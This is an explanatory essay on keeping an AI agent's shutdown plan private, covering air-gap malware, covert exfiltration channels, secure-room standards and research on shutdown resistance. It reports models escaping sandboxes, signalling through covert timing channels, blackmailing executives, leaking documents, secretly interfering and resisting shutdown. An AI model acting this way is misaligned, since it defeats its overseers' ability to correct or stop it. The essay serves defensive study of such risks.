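In 2021 ESET reviewed every publicly known set of malicious tools for attacking air-gapped networks and counted 17, four of which had come to light in the first half of 2020. All 17 were designed for spying, and at least one could also carry out sabotage. All attacked Windows computers and used USB drives to carry data across the gap.

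Most of the attackers didn't need an accomplice inside. They first infected a computer with an internet connection, often through an email. When somebody plugged a USB drive into that computer, the malware copied itself onto the drive. When that person later used the drive on the isolated network, the malware collected files and stored them on the drive, to be sent to the attackers once the drive was back in the connected computer. In rarer cases, the attackers had no connected computer to work from, and the evidence pointed to somebody on site who prepared the drive and collected the stolen data.

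About half of the tool sets could only send data out. Their operators could not give the malware new instructions once it was inside, so it carried out fixed tasks. It usually searched for files and copied them, which would be enough to steal a halt plan.

ESET attributes all the tool sets to well-resourced groups of the kind that usually work for governments. An AI that had broken into an office computer would be in much the same position as those remote attackers: unable to physically reach the isolated computer, but with access to a machine into which people plug drives. None of the 17 cases involved an AI, and getting malware to run on an unfamiliar isolated computer is harder than reading a mailbox. The overseers can remove the problem by never plugging a drive that has been in another computer into the isolated one.

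Attackers have continued to use USB drives to cross air gaps since the review. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports that a group called GoldenJackal used them to steal sensitive information from European governments' air-gapped systems at least three times.

There have probably been more cases than the known ones. Security companies discover much of the malware they find through reports that their software sends from customers' computers, and an isolated computer sends none. ESET notes that several of the tool sets were active for many years before anyone exposed them.

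### Covert channels demonstrated in laboratories

Researchers have shown that an isolated computer can also send data out through covert channels that use sound, radio waves, heat, light or the power supply. Mordechai Guri's team at Ben-Gurion University in Israel has published many of the experiments.

All of these channels require malware already running on the isolated computer and a suitable receiver nearby. *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) compares the data rates that earlier teams reported and adds a new channel, which uses a computer's control over its USB devices. The table gives rates from that comparison and the time each channel would take to send a 2,000-character page.

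| Class | Experiment | Data rate | Receiver | Time for one page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | MOSQUITO | 10–166 bits per second | Another computer's speakers or headphones | 27 minutes to 96 seconds |
| Sound | CASPER | Up to 20 bits per second | Microphone | 13 minutes or more |
| Radio | USBee | 160–640 bits per second | Software-defined radio | 100 to 25 seconds |
| Magnetic field | MAGNETO | Up to 5 bits per second | Phone's magnetic sensor | 53 minutes or more |
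| Heat | BitWhisper | 1–8 bits per hour | Heat sensor | 22 months to 12 weeks |
| Light | SPECTER, visible device activity | Up to 1 bit per second | Person or camera with a clear view | 4.4 hours or more |
| Power | SPECTER, phone charging | 0.2–0.25 bits per second | Phone plugged into the computer | 22 to 18 hours |
| Power | PowerHammer | 10 or 1,000 bits per second | Current sensor on the power line | 27 minutes or 16 seconds |

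A page of 2,000 characters, at 8 bits each, is 16,000 bits. Sending it at 10 bits per second takes about 27 minutes. This assumes the receiver gets every bit right the first time. On a noisy channel, the sender would have to repeat some bits, which would take longer.

These attacks covered short distances. BitWhisper worked between computers up to 40 centimetres apart, CASPER over up to 1.5 metres and MOSQUITO over up to 9 metres. When Choi and colleagues tried to receive SPECTER's signals by radio, they used an antenna touching the USB cable.

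The attacks' preconditions narrow the threat further. SPECTER needs administrator rights on the isolated computer. It may also interrupt a device or make a charging symbol appear and disappear, so an attacker might have to wait until nobody is watching. Guri's smartwatch attack requires compromising both the isolated computer and a watch worn nearby. The watch receives sound too high for people to hear and passes the data on through its own internet connection.

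An AI that controls ordinary office devices has receivers for some of these channels but not others. Microphones are common, and a security camera might see a blinking light on the laptop, but a current sensor on the power line or a software-defined radio would be unusual.

Getting the malware in is a bigger obstacle, because it has to cross the air gap before it can send anything. If it arrived on a USB drive that will go back to a connected computer, it can copy a whole document onto that drive in less than a second. A covert channel is therefore useful mainly when malware has got in but no drive or other device will come out. This may be why ESET found no confirmed real attack that had used one. Such attacks may also be harder to discover than malicious files on a drive, and ESET mentions unconfirmed sightings. It still advises organisations to deal with USB drives before covert channels,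 which is sound advice for the four people too.

### Short secrets and long recordings

Slow channels protect large files much better than small ones. Suppose malware on the offline laptop recorded an hour of the overseers' conversation through its built-in microphone. Speech compressed to 8,000 bits per second would total 28.8 million bits and take about 33 days to send at 10 bits per second. A transcript of the same hour might have 54,000 characters, which would take 12 hours to send at the same rate.

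The decision is far shorter. "Halt Thursday 09:00" is 19 characters, or 152 bits, and would take about 15 seconds to send. A 20-character password would take 16 seconds, or about 13 minutes at SPECTER's slowest rate. Choi and colleagues therefore present their channel as a threat to short secrets such as passwords and encryption keys. A yes-or-no answer is a single bit, which even BitWhisper could send within an hour.

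Limiting how long the laptop is on therefore helps against the theft of recordings but does little to hide a decision. Removing the receivers works better. If the overseers leave phones, watches and other computers outside and no camera can see the laptop, most of the channels in the table have no receiver. Running the laptop on its battery should also cut off a sensor on the building's power line, since the laptop then draws no current from it.

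### How AI developers isolate their models

AI developers have been strengthening the isolation around their models since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got past network restrictions and attacked Hugging Face. The attack compromised four services in all, according to *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026). Security experts told Alspach that ordinary network restrictions may no longer be enough for the models with the strongest hacking abilities, and that developers may need to test these models behind an air gap.

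OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company first paused its most advanced models in research jobs where they could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the jobs one by one before letting them resume. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for model-written code. It also designed its network controls so that breaking into one job or supporting service isn't enough to reach the internet. OpenAI says this work was very expensive and delayed its research.

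In September 2026, a model nevertheless reached the internet, and OpenAI suspended its main training work for almost two weeks. The next month, OpenAI announced that it had ended live internet access during the training of its most advanced models. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that the models now use a stored copy of the web instead. OpenAI plans to keep this rule until it has developed stronger security.

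This is weaker than an air gap. OpenAI has said publicly that complete isolation isn't feasible yet because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections. The stored web pages may also include published halt procedures.

OpenAI tested the new barriers by telling its strongest models to break through them, using hundreds of billions of tokens. According to Kitson, some models escaped from their sandboxes, and others communicated between isolated machines through a covert channel by manipulating the timing of the hardware. This is better evidence about AI than the laboratory experiments with sound and heat, because the models themselves carried out the attacks. But they were acting on instructions, and the messages passed between machines inside the training environment. The tests don't show that a model could reach a switched-off laptop in another building, or one that shares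 no hardware with it.

OpenAI has since contributed fixes to several of the open-source programs involved and added systems to detect covert communication. It says that its monitors currently catch every attempt to get around its security, but that more capable models may find unknown weaknesses. Outsiders would find it hard to check the claim about the monitors, because any attempt the monitors missed would not appear in their records.

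Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has had similar trouble. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three cases of unauthorised access by its models to a configuration error in another company's test environment, which left the models connected to the internet. In October, Anthropic described less serious cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), including one where Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

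Some organisations run AI entirely behind an air gap. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a product that lets US government agencies run and train open models on isolated computers with their own data. Overseers could in principle use such a model to help draft a halt plan without exposing the plan to the AI they oversee, provided that the model is separate from that AI and its logs stay on the isolated computers.

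These measures restrict models during training and testing or inside isolated systems, but not an agent that a company has already connected to its mail and calendars. The agent's overseers would have to isolate their own plan from it instead. OpenAI's security practices are a partial precedent. Dataconomy, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company keeps proprietary technology on offline computers and controls entry to some office areas with fingerprint scans. While it was developing its o1 model, only staff with clearance for the project could discuss it in shared offices. That rule covered spoken information, which an air gap around a computer doesn't protect.

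## Rooms built for confidential talk

An air gap can protect the halt plan on the laptop, but the four people still have to discuss it aloud. The US government has detailed rules for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms where people handle its most closely held intelligence. *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher, 2026) describes secure rooms as much like ordinary offices except for their strange locks, heavy doors and lack of personal devices. Fisher, a security manager at Honeywell Aerospace, calls a well-built SCIF "immune to even the most sophisticated eavesdropping techniques", which is far more than the official rules guarantee.

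The main public rulebook is the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission*, an article by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, says that this edition, version 1.5.1, still applied after a policy change in May 2026. The Center is preparing a replacement.

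Many SCIFs don't meet even the current rules. In May 2025, Tessa Dutko, a policy officer at the Center, told a committee of US officials and contractors that rooms built to older standards made up half or more of all SCIFs (NISPPAC, 2025). The Center had told the owners of these rooms to plan upgrades and finish them by the end of 2028. According to Cushman & Wakefield, the Center withdrew the planning requirement on 4 May 2026, which left no common deadline.

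### Walls, doors and windows

A SCIF's perimeter includes its floor, its ceiling and every place where a duct, pipe or cable passes through. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center suggests a standard wall with three layers of plasterboard, sound-absorbing filling and sealed edges. The wall must run from the true floor to the true ceiling. Many office partitions stop at a suspended ceiling, so sound can pass over them.

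Each SCIF has only one main entrance. Every door for people must close by itself and have an alarm, and the Center recommends an entrance lobby where practical, to block the view and reduce escaping sound. Designers should avoid windows if they can, and any window must stay shut and block sight and sound. Ducts need sound protection too, and large ones need bars to stop anyone climbing through.

A SCIF can have some areas where people may read restricted material on a screen but not discuss it, and others where they may discuss it but not store it. Overseers could similarly keep the written halt plan out of the room where they talk.

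A "temporary secure working area" is closer to what a small group could manage. People may use one for less than 40 hours a month, for up to a year, and may not store secrets there. It needs no special construction, but it must meet the same soundproofing standards as a permanent room if people discuss secrets in it.

### What STC 45 and STC 50 mean

Sound transmission class (STC) is a single-number rating of how well a wall or door blocks speech. A laboratory measures how much sound gets through at 16 pitches between 125 and 4,000 hertz and compares the results with a standard curve.

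The SCIF rules use two levels of soundproofing. Through an STC 45 wall, a person outside may faintly hear loud speech but can't understand it. Through an STC 50 wall, even very loud sounds are faint or inaudible. The higher level applies to conference rooms and places with loudspeakers.

Suppose people speak at 60 decibels behind an STC 50 wall. As a rough estimate, the wall reduces the sound by 50 decibels, so the speech reaches the other side at about 10 decibels. If the background noise in a quiet office is 35 decibels, the speech is 25 decibels weaker, or about a three-hundredth of the noise's power. With an STC 45 wall, the speech would arrive at about 15 decibels. Amplified sound needs more protection because a loudspeaker at 80 decibels would still reach about 30 decibels behind the STC 50 wall, close to the background noise.

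This subtraction is approximate because a wall blocks some pitches better than others. Low pitches usually get through more easily, and the test ignores those below 125 hertz. That error does limited harm, because consonants depend on higher pitches. The level outside also depends on the size of the wall and how much the next room echoes.

A weak door matters more. Suppose a door takes up a tenth of an STC 50 wall and blocks only 30 decibels. The fraction of sound power that gets through the whole wall is then

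0.9 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.1 × 10⁻³ ≈ 0.00011,

which is a loss of about 40 decibels. The door lets through more than ten times as much sound as the rest of the wall. For this reason, the doors of a SCIF used for discussion must meet the sound requirements as well as the walls.

Builders can also leave gaps that a laboratory sample doesn't have, so the finished room needs testing. Dutko told NISPPAC that the test was often "a 'can you hear me?' type of test", in which one person talks and another listens outside. The Center planned to require instrument measurements instead. A listening test is still useful to the four people, because it costs nothing and quickly reveals a door that lets sound through.

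A room can pass every acoustic test and still be open to an eavesdropper with the right equipment, because sensors can detect speech that a person outside can't hear. The SCIF sound rules are meant to stop people outside from accidentally overhearing a conversation, and they expressly exclude deliberate technical interception. A sensor attached to the wall can measure its vibrations directly, before the sound fades into the noise of the corridor. Some sensors work even when no sound leaves the room, such as the radar that told speakers apart through the window of a soundproof room.

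### Official limits on radio emissions

Fisher describes a finished SCIF as essentially a Faraday cage, a conductive enclosure that blocks radio waves. The current rules don't require every SCIF to be one. A specialist called a certified TEMPEST technical authority reviews the plans and decides whether the room needs protection against leaking radio signals.

That decision depends partly on the "inspectable space", roughly the area around the equipment where the owner could find and remove an eavesdropper's receiver. If people process secrets electronically and the signals would still be too strong at the edge of that space, the builder has to add shielding, and the suggested method is to put foil inside the wall. This test updates the 1950s rule that stations control 200 feet in every direction, and is more careful because it considers the building and its equipment as well as the distance.

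A separate National Security Agency standard, NSA 94-106, is much stricter. It calls for shielding of up to 100 decibels at frequencies up to 10 gigahertz, which lets through only one part in ten billion of the signal's power. The three office walls in Kuhn's flat-panel experiment provided 8.1 decibels. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, published by In Compliance Magazine, says people in the industry often confuse the two sets of requirements. Standard SCIF construction does not reach the NSA level by itself, because foil in the walls does little to stop signals leaking through gaps around doors, ducts and cables.

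Agencies also differ in the testing and shielding they require. According to NISPPAC's *Public Meeting Report for the 74th Meeting* (2025), the CIA accredits rooms without TEMPEST testing if owners build them to its standards. Since July 2023, the US Navy has required radio shielding in all its new SCIFs, and in existing ones when they are renovated, according to a post on TEMPEST by the security company Adamo Security.

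The next edition is likely to be stricter. In *Leasing SCIF Space*, Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025) expected it to require shielding in walls, ceilings and doors, and warned that many existing rooms would need a complete rebuild. They wrote as if the change had already taken effect, but contractors were still waiting for the new standard in March 2026.

Contractors doubt that the extra shielding is worth the cost. At a March 2026 meeting, their representative Christopher Stolkey complained that a draft government tool for assessing TEMPEST risk tended to rate everything as high (NISPPAC, 2026). He suspected that security chiefs with an extra million dollars to spend would first mention insiders, computer intrusion and suppliers. Contractors have an interest in saying this because they pay for the rebuilding. But their priorities fit the evidence about AI, which can read email far more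 easily than pick up a video cable's emissions.

### Telephones and personal devices

A fault or tampering can leave an ordinary desk phone's microphone live after somebody hangs up, so SCIF rules call for telephones that cannot transmit sound from the room while hung up. The rules also cover cables, wireless networks and emergency loudspeakers. Loudspeakers are included because they can work in reverse, as crude microphones.

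Phones, watches and other personal devices usually stay outside. Agencies can approve exceptions, which the rules group by risk. Hearing aids and other medical devices are a hard case because some contain microphones and radios, but their owners can't simply leave them in a locker.

Dutko described a draft procedure for such devices. It gives each device a code for what it can do and each room a code for the technologies that could threaten it. Comparing the codes shows where a problem might arise, though the agency can still accept the risk. The same approach would suit the four people better than a list of banned products, because a list that bans phones might leave out a mouse or a hearing aid, while checking whether a device can record or transmit covers all of them.

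### Inspection and accreditation

Accreditation means that officials have formally inspected a room and approved it for intelligence information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *ODNI Issues New Security Standards for Intel Facilities* (2010). Other US intelligence agencies must then accept the room unless it has a waiver from the rules.

Before construction starts, an accrediting official assesses who might want to spy on the room, what they could do, how likely they are to try and how much harm would follow. The official then approves the design and a security plan for the building site. Specially trained technicians can watch workers who lack security clearance, because hiding a device in a wall is much easier before the wall is closed up.

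The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that manufacturers' claims to sell ready-made SCIFs may be inaccurate. A product may meet the construction rules, but the official approves a particular room, including its location, neighbours and procedures. Since 2022, approvals have had to include an expiry date where one applies, according to Adamo Security's *What’s different in ICS 705-02, released in early 2022*.

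Accreditation takes 12 to 18 months, according to Stolkey, and Fisher says building to the current standard costs several times as much as building a normal office. Accreditation also requires a government sponsor, so an AI developer without classified work could build the same kind of room but not get it accredited. The four people can't wait a year to decide whether to halt their agent, so they would need a suitable room before an incident.

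### Two bugs that inspections missed

In 1945 Soviet schoolchildren gave the US ambassador in Moscow a carved wooden copy of the Great Seal of the United States. It hung in the ambassador's residence for seven years with a listening device inside that had no battery or wires. Soviet operators aimed a radio signal at the device from outside. Speech in the room moved a thin membrane in the device, which changed the signal that came back.

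Routine searches found nothing, because the device gave off a signal only while someone was aiming one at it. British radio operators in Moscow eventually overheard conversations on the air, prompting a more determined search. In 1952 the ambassador, George Kennan, dictated aloud while a technician moved around the residence with a receiver. The technician picked up his voice and traced it to the seal.

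Soundproof walls would not have stopped the bug in the gift, because it was already inside the room. Radio shielding would have helped, because the eavesdroppers' signal had to pass through it twice, once on the way in and once on the way out. A wall that weakened radio by 30 decibels would have weakened the signal by 60 in total. Refusing to hang the gift would have been cheaper than shielding the room.

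In the second case, Soviet agents hid devices in 16 IBM electric typewriters used at the US embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad. The devices sensed the movement of the typewriters' metal parts, identified which characters people were typing, and sent the results by radio in short bursts. The earliest had been in place since 1976, so they worked for up to eight years.

Inspectors missed the bugs in the American embassy's equipment because the operators could switch the devices off, and their transmissions were hard to distinguish from a local television signal. The search began after an ally found a bug in its own equipment and warned the Americans. In 1984 the National Security Agency quietly replaced the embassy's electronic equipment, shipped tonnes of it home and X-rayed it piece by piece. An X-ray of a typewriter's power switch revealed the first device.

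In both cases, the device came into the building inside something useful or attractive, and routine inspections missed it until an ally's warning led to its discovery. Encryption couldn't have protected the typed messages, because the typewriters leaked them before anyone encrypted them. These old cases are still a good reason to keep a meeting room nearly empty, even though inspectors now have better tools. Inspectors can check a table and four chairs far more thoroughly than a room full of electronics.

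### The Signal chat

In March 2025, senior US officials used Signal, an end-to-end encrypted messenger, to discuss air strikes on Yemen. The national security adviser, Michael Waltz, had added Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of *The Atlantic*, to the group by mistake. Goldberg could read the messages as they arrived, including the planned strike times that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, posted shortly before the attack.

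Goldberg received the messages because he was in the group, not because anyone broke the encryption. *The Guardian* later reported that Waltz's phone had saved Goldberg's number under another official's name, after the phone's software suggested updating the contact.

The officials also had a suitable room available. Goldberg noted that most officials of their rank have a SCIF at home. The failure was in their conduct, because they chose a convenient channel over an approved one and didn't check who was in the group. The four people could make the same mistake after a private meeting if one of them sends the others a summary by phone.

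### When the suspected listener is inside the organisation

Rules for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs) assume that vetted people are inside the perimeter and the eavesdropper is outside. An AI that runs an organisation's building may have access to sensors already installed both inside and outside the room. At least one published proposal would have people use SCIFs to plan against a rogue AI, but that works only if the AI doesn't control the equipment in those rooms.

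AI already runs some building systems. In 2018 Google said an AI was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres, using readings taken every five minutes from thousands of sensors. Readings that far apart can't capture speech, but in an office, similar readings might show that a normally empty room had warmed up. The experiment that recovered speech from ventilation pressure sensors showed that faster sensors could reveal more.

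SCIF rules call for owners to identify the room's heating, lighting and power systems and their connections to the outside, so that intruders can't reach the room through a maintenance contractor's network. Overseers can use this information to check which systems send data to an AI. The simplest remedy is to give the room manual controls, with no networked thermostat or presence detector.

A SCIF's alarm system includes sensors inside the perimeter, and the rules require a record of who switched it off. That record is useful after a burglary, but an AI that can read it may also learn who opened the room and when. The US defence department made a related point in May 2025, when it told NISPPAC that AI helps adversaries combine seemingly harmless data into something dangerous. Overseers could keep the alarm's records on an isolated system or, for a room that stores nothing between meetings,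 use a mechanical lock and no alarm.

Inspection tools need similar care. Inspectors searching for hidden transmitters have to pick out suspicious signals from the many harmless ones in a city, and AI does this kind of sorting well. But if the suspected AI does the sorting, it could leave a signal out of the report, much as Stuxnet hid its sabotage from the plant's operators. An inspector can hide a harmless test transmitter and see whether the software reports it. This would catch a broken tool but might not catch one that reports the test signal and omits a real one, so a person should also examine the unsorted readings on equipment that has never been connected to the AI.

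AI may also influence the rules themselves. Minutes from NISPPAC (2026) record that contractors planned an AI-assisted review of the wider US industrial security programme, with human experts checking the results. The contractors expected to deliver recommendations within four months. Nothing suggests that an AI has tried to weaken a security rule, but the experts' checks are a sensible precaution. The experts will need to look for missing recommendations as well as bad ones, and missing ones are harder to spot.

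An AI is in some ways easier to guard against than a foreign intelligence service, because without human help it can't plant a bug in a carved seal or a typewriter, or attach a sensor to a wall. Overseers whose only concern is an AI using existing devices can therefore avoid much of the cost of a SCIF, including the guarded construction site and probably the full radio shielding. An inner room with no electronics, and a door that keeps speech from reaching microphones in the corridor, provides most of the benefit. People should also choose what goes into the room without the agent's help, since an agent that orders office supplies could otherwise influence the choice.

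OpenAI's fingerprint scanners and its clearance rule for the o1 project limit which people can listen, but they don't stop a device in the room from recording. If the scanners keep a log, an AI that can read it could also learn who was there.

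## Does a shutdown plan need to be secret?

Preparing a private room and keeping quiet about what is decided there both take effort. The four people need to do these things only if the agent might act on what it learns. Researchers have tested, mostly in simulations, how AI models respond to news of their own shutdown. Some models resisted, but clearer instructions often made them comply even though they knew they would be shut down.

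### What models did when they learned of a shutdown

In 2025 Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers the job of overseeing email at a fictional company. Each model could read every message and send its own without approval. The messages revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model later that day. Nobody told the models to blackmail anyone, but many threatened to expose the affair unless the executive called off the replacement.

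Anthropic ran each model 100 times in each of two versions of the scenario. In one, it told the model to promote American interests, and the replacement had opposing goals. In the other, it gave the model no goal, and according to the messages the replacement had the same priorities but performed better. The table gives the blackmail rates for half of the models.

| Model | Replacement with opposing goals | Replacement with the same goals |
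|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% |

The reason for the replacement greatly affected GPT-4.1's behavior but hardly affected Claude Opus 4's. In a control version, Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals. The models could still read about the affair, but none used it for blackmail.

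Anthropic deliberately left the models few alternatives. The messages implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that the chief executive and the board could not be reached, and that anyone who took over from the executive would also go ahead with the replacement. Anthropic also repeatedly adjusted the scenario to make two of its own models more likely to misbehave. The rates therefore come from a scenario where blackmail looked like the only option, and are a poor guide to how often an ordinary office agent would try it. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

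The models may also have suspected a test. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was being tested, the model called the situation real in 21% of 500 runs and a test in 65%. It used blackmail in 55% of the runs it called real and in 6.5% of those it called a test. This suggests tests could underestimate the problem, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its behaviour.

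Hiding the replacement would have removed only one of the causes. In another experiment, the messages guaranteed that the model would stay in place, but the company was abandoning the goal Anthropic had given the model. Every model leaked confidential documents to a supposed rival, in anywhere from 4% of runs for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 100% for three others. An agent that objects to what its company is doing may therefore act against it even if its overseers keep their shutdown plan secret.

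Lynch, Hughes and colleagues note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026) that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing the blackmail seen in the original tests. They then looked for new failures in newer models. In one simulation, the model worked as a research agent at an AI company and learned from the team's chat that its colleagues had overruled its objection to altering another model. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Another model interfered secretly once, and the other ten never did so in 200 runs, though all of them sometimes intervened openly without permission.

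In the clearest of these runs, the project leader found out by asking Gemini directly whether it had carried out the approved work. So checking on an agent can work where keeping it uninformed has failed. Lynch and colleagues warn that they searched for scenarios that would go wrong, and that 20 runs per model are too few to rank them.

### The button and the unfinished task

A model can also learn of a shutdown by watching somebody start it. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* (Palisade Research, February 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model was assigned to patrol a room using a robot dog. The room contained a large red button that would switch the robot off, and the model could see through the robot's camera. After seeing a person press the button, the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation.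 Ten trials are too few to show whether the two rates really differ. Telling the model to allow the shutdown made interference less common in simulation but didn't eliminate it.

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, reports the largest set of tests, with more than 100,000 trials across 13 models. The models worked on a series of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it got round the shutdown and answered more problems.

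*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosophical analysis of such evidence, summarises how often models resisted shutdown. Without an instruction to allow the shutdown, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction in the user's message reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave the shutdown priority over everything else.

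Schlatter and colleagues report rates of up to 97% even when models were explicitly told to leave the shutdown mechanism alone. The instruction's placement probably explains part of the difference, because models obeyed it less often in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) than in the user's message. A company would hope for the opposite, since the system prompt is the natural place for a permanent rule about shutdown.

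In these two experiments, the robot saw the button and the maths models received a notice, so a soundproof room would not have prevented the interference. To keep a model like these from resisting, overseers have to make the shutdown fast, make the mechanism hard to interfere with, or give the model better instructions.

### Two replies to the evidence

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, looked for a simpler explanation than a drive to survive. Its paper *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes a test modelled on an earlier version of the maths experiment. The researchers used a stricter standard, counting a model as compliant only if its next action was to request the problem that would shut it down.

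With the original instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with the shutdown in 7% of 1,000 runs. When the instructions included a warning that a shutdown notice might come and an order to obey it, Gemini complied in 84%. It had orders both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and in every remaining failure it wrote in its reasoning about finishing its task or saving its progress.

The researchers then wrote instructions that gave the shutdown clear priority and explained how to comply. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. It did so again when the researchers told it they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time across 500 runs. In another test, the researchers used the original instructions but made the shutdown request only after the models had submitted their answers. All three models complied every time.

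This is the best available evidence that an AI can know about its shutdown and still accept it. It also suggests that, as a simple precaution, the four people could halt their agent between tasks if the shutdown can wait.

Google DeepMind did not present its wording as a general solution. Resistance might return in a slightly different test, and Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than DeepMind's own when the researchers tried them. Gemini also raised the possibility that the notice was part of a puzzle in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply with the original instructions, and in 89% of the failures after an advance warning. The researchers concluded that the experiment was better evidence of accidents caused by unclear orders than of a model pursuing its own agenda, but they didn't rule out a mild preference for staying on.

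A commenter on the post objected that the models might still have recognised shutdown as an obstacle to their goals but given more weight to the instructions. Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off. On this view, an instruction about shutdown blocks one harmful action without changing the reasoning behind it, so the AI might take another action that nobody thought to forbid. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that wanting to finish an assigned task is enough to explain the results, without a general drive for self-preservation. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because both predict that clear instructions will work.

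Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, and doesn't expect critics to dispute that some future ones will. But Thorstad thinks the experiments don't support the further claim that AI systems are likely to resist when their actions would cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad gives four reasons, using Schlatter and colleagues' work as the most comprehensive example. First, nothing in the maths task could cause serious harm. Second, the work is one study of one task. Third, the resistance that persisted despite instructions came largely from Grok 4, one of the 13 models, which other researchers already considered unusually risky. Fourth, DeepMind's clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in the three models it tested.

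The first reason is the most persuasive. A model that skips a shutdown notice to finish some arithmetic might behave quite differently if people told it that continuing would kill them. The other reasons are weaker for anyone planning an actual shutdown. Anthropic's simulations and the robot test cover other tasks, but they are also artificial, and the results for the other twelve models don't help a company that uses the one that resisted.

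Thorstad also reads DeepMind's results as evidence that explaining the reason for a shutdown helps. But the researchers added the news that the model would be wiped and replaced to instructions that had already produced full compliance. The bad news didn't undo the effect of those clear instructions, but this doesn't show that an explanation would work without them.

The four people need less evidence than Thorstad asks for, because their agent could delay Thursday's halt without threatening humanity, by forging one email or misleading one operator. The experiments make this plausible enough to justify simple precautions, such as keeping the date out of the shared calendar, but they don't show that it is likely.

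### A chess game with hidden pieces

A variant of chess illustrates the case for secrecy. White sees only its own pieces and Black's pawns, while Black sees the whole board. Black writes down each non-pawn move and announces it only if it captures something or gives check. White sometimes attempts a move that a hidden piece makes illegal and has to try again.

People whose phones and cameras an AI can read are like a chess player who can't see the opponent's pieces but whose own pieces are visible. The AI has access to their plans, while they have to guess at its plans. If they can talk in private, the AI has to guess too, and must prepare for several possible moves instead of one. That takes effort it could otherwise use to plan ahead.

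One-sided knowledge is valuable to an opponent, but the analogy applies only if the AI is an opponent. In DeepMind's test, models that understood what people wanted complied when asked to shut down. Overseers who hide everything from a cooperative AI gain nothing and lose any help it could have given, such as an orderly handover of its unfinished work.

If an operator can cut off an AI agent in a second and nothing the agent does beforehand can prevent it, knowing about the shutdown in advance is of almost no use to the agent. Secrecy matters more when a shutdown takes more steps, involves more people or requires notice to customers. But even a short delay can give software enough time to act. In Anthropic's demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 wrote its threat about seven minutes before its scheduled shutdown.

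Overseers can also reduce an AI agent's advantage by recording and checking what it does, which doesn't require them to hide anything. Chess is fair in a similar way, since both players see the whole board. Monitoring may also reveal whether the agent is working against its overseers at all. However, monitoring is imperfect, and an AI's intentions are harder to inspect than a chessboard, so it can't replace privacy entirely.

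Both players in the variant know the rules, and only the positions and moves are hidden, which is close to the arrangement cryptographers recommend.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of requirements for military ciphers. One was that a cipher must remain secure even if the enemy learns its design. Only the key, a short piece of information that users can easily change, needs to stay secret. Cryptographers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle.

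The reasoning applies to much more than ciphers. A design is likely to leak because many people have to know it to build, operate and repair the system. Replacing a leaked design is slow and expensive, while replacing a leaked key takes minutes. Openness also lets outsiders look for mistakes. A designer who relies on secrecy may not hear about a flaw until an attacker uses it.

A shutdown mechanism is hard to keep secret. Electricians, network engineers and operators know how it works, and its manuals may be in folders that an AI assistant can search. If anyone has described it online, a model may have learned about it in training. Overseers should therefore assume that the agent knows the mechanism, and ask whether the shutdown would still work.

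The comparison with ciphers is imperfect, because mathematicians can study a cipher for decades, while a company's shutdown procedure depends on its own software, wiring and staff. A detailed public description might help an AI find weaknesses before anyone else does. That risk is a reason to test the mechanism thoroughly, as OpenAI did when it told its strongest models to break through its new barriers. It is also a reason to be slow to publish details that outsiders don't need, but it doesn't justify relying on a plan that works only if the AI doesn't know about it.

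Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the ideal would be an AI that knew the whole plan, including the time, and still had no reason to resist. Some researchers are trying to train such agents. Thorstad describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who used simple grid games to train agents to have no preference between running for a short time and a long time. The agents collect coins and can press a button to make the game longer. A successful agent is equally likely to end up with each available game length, and collects as many coins as it can in the time it has.

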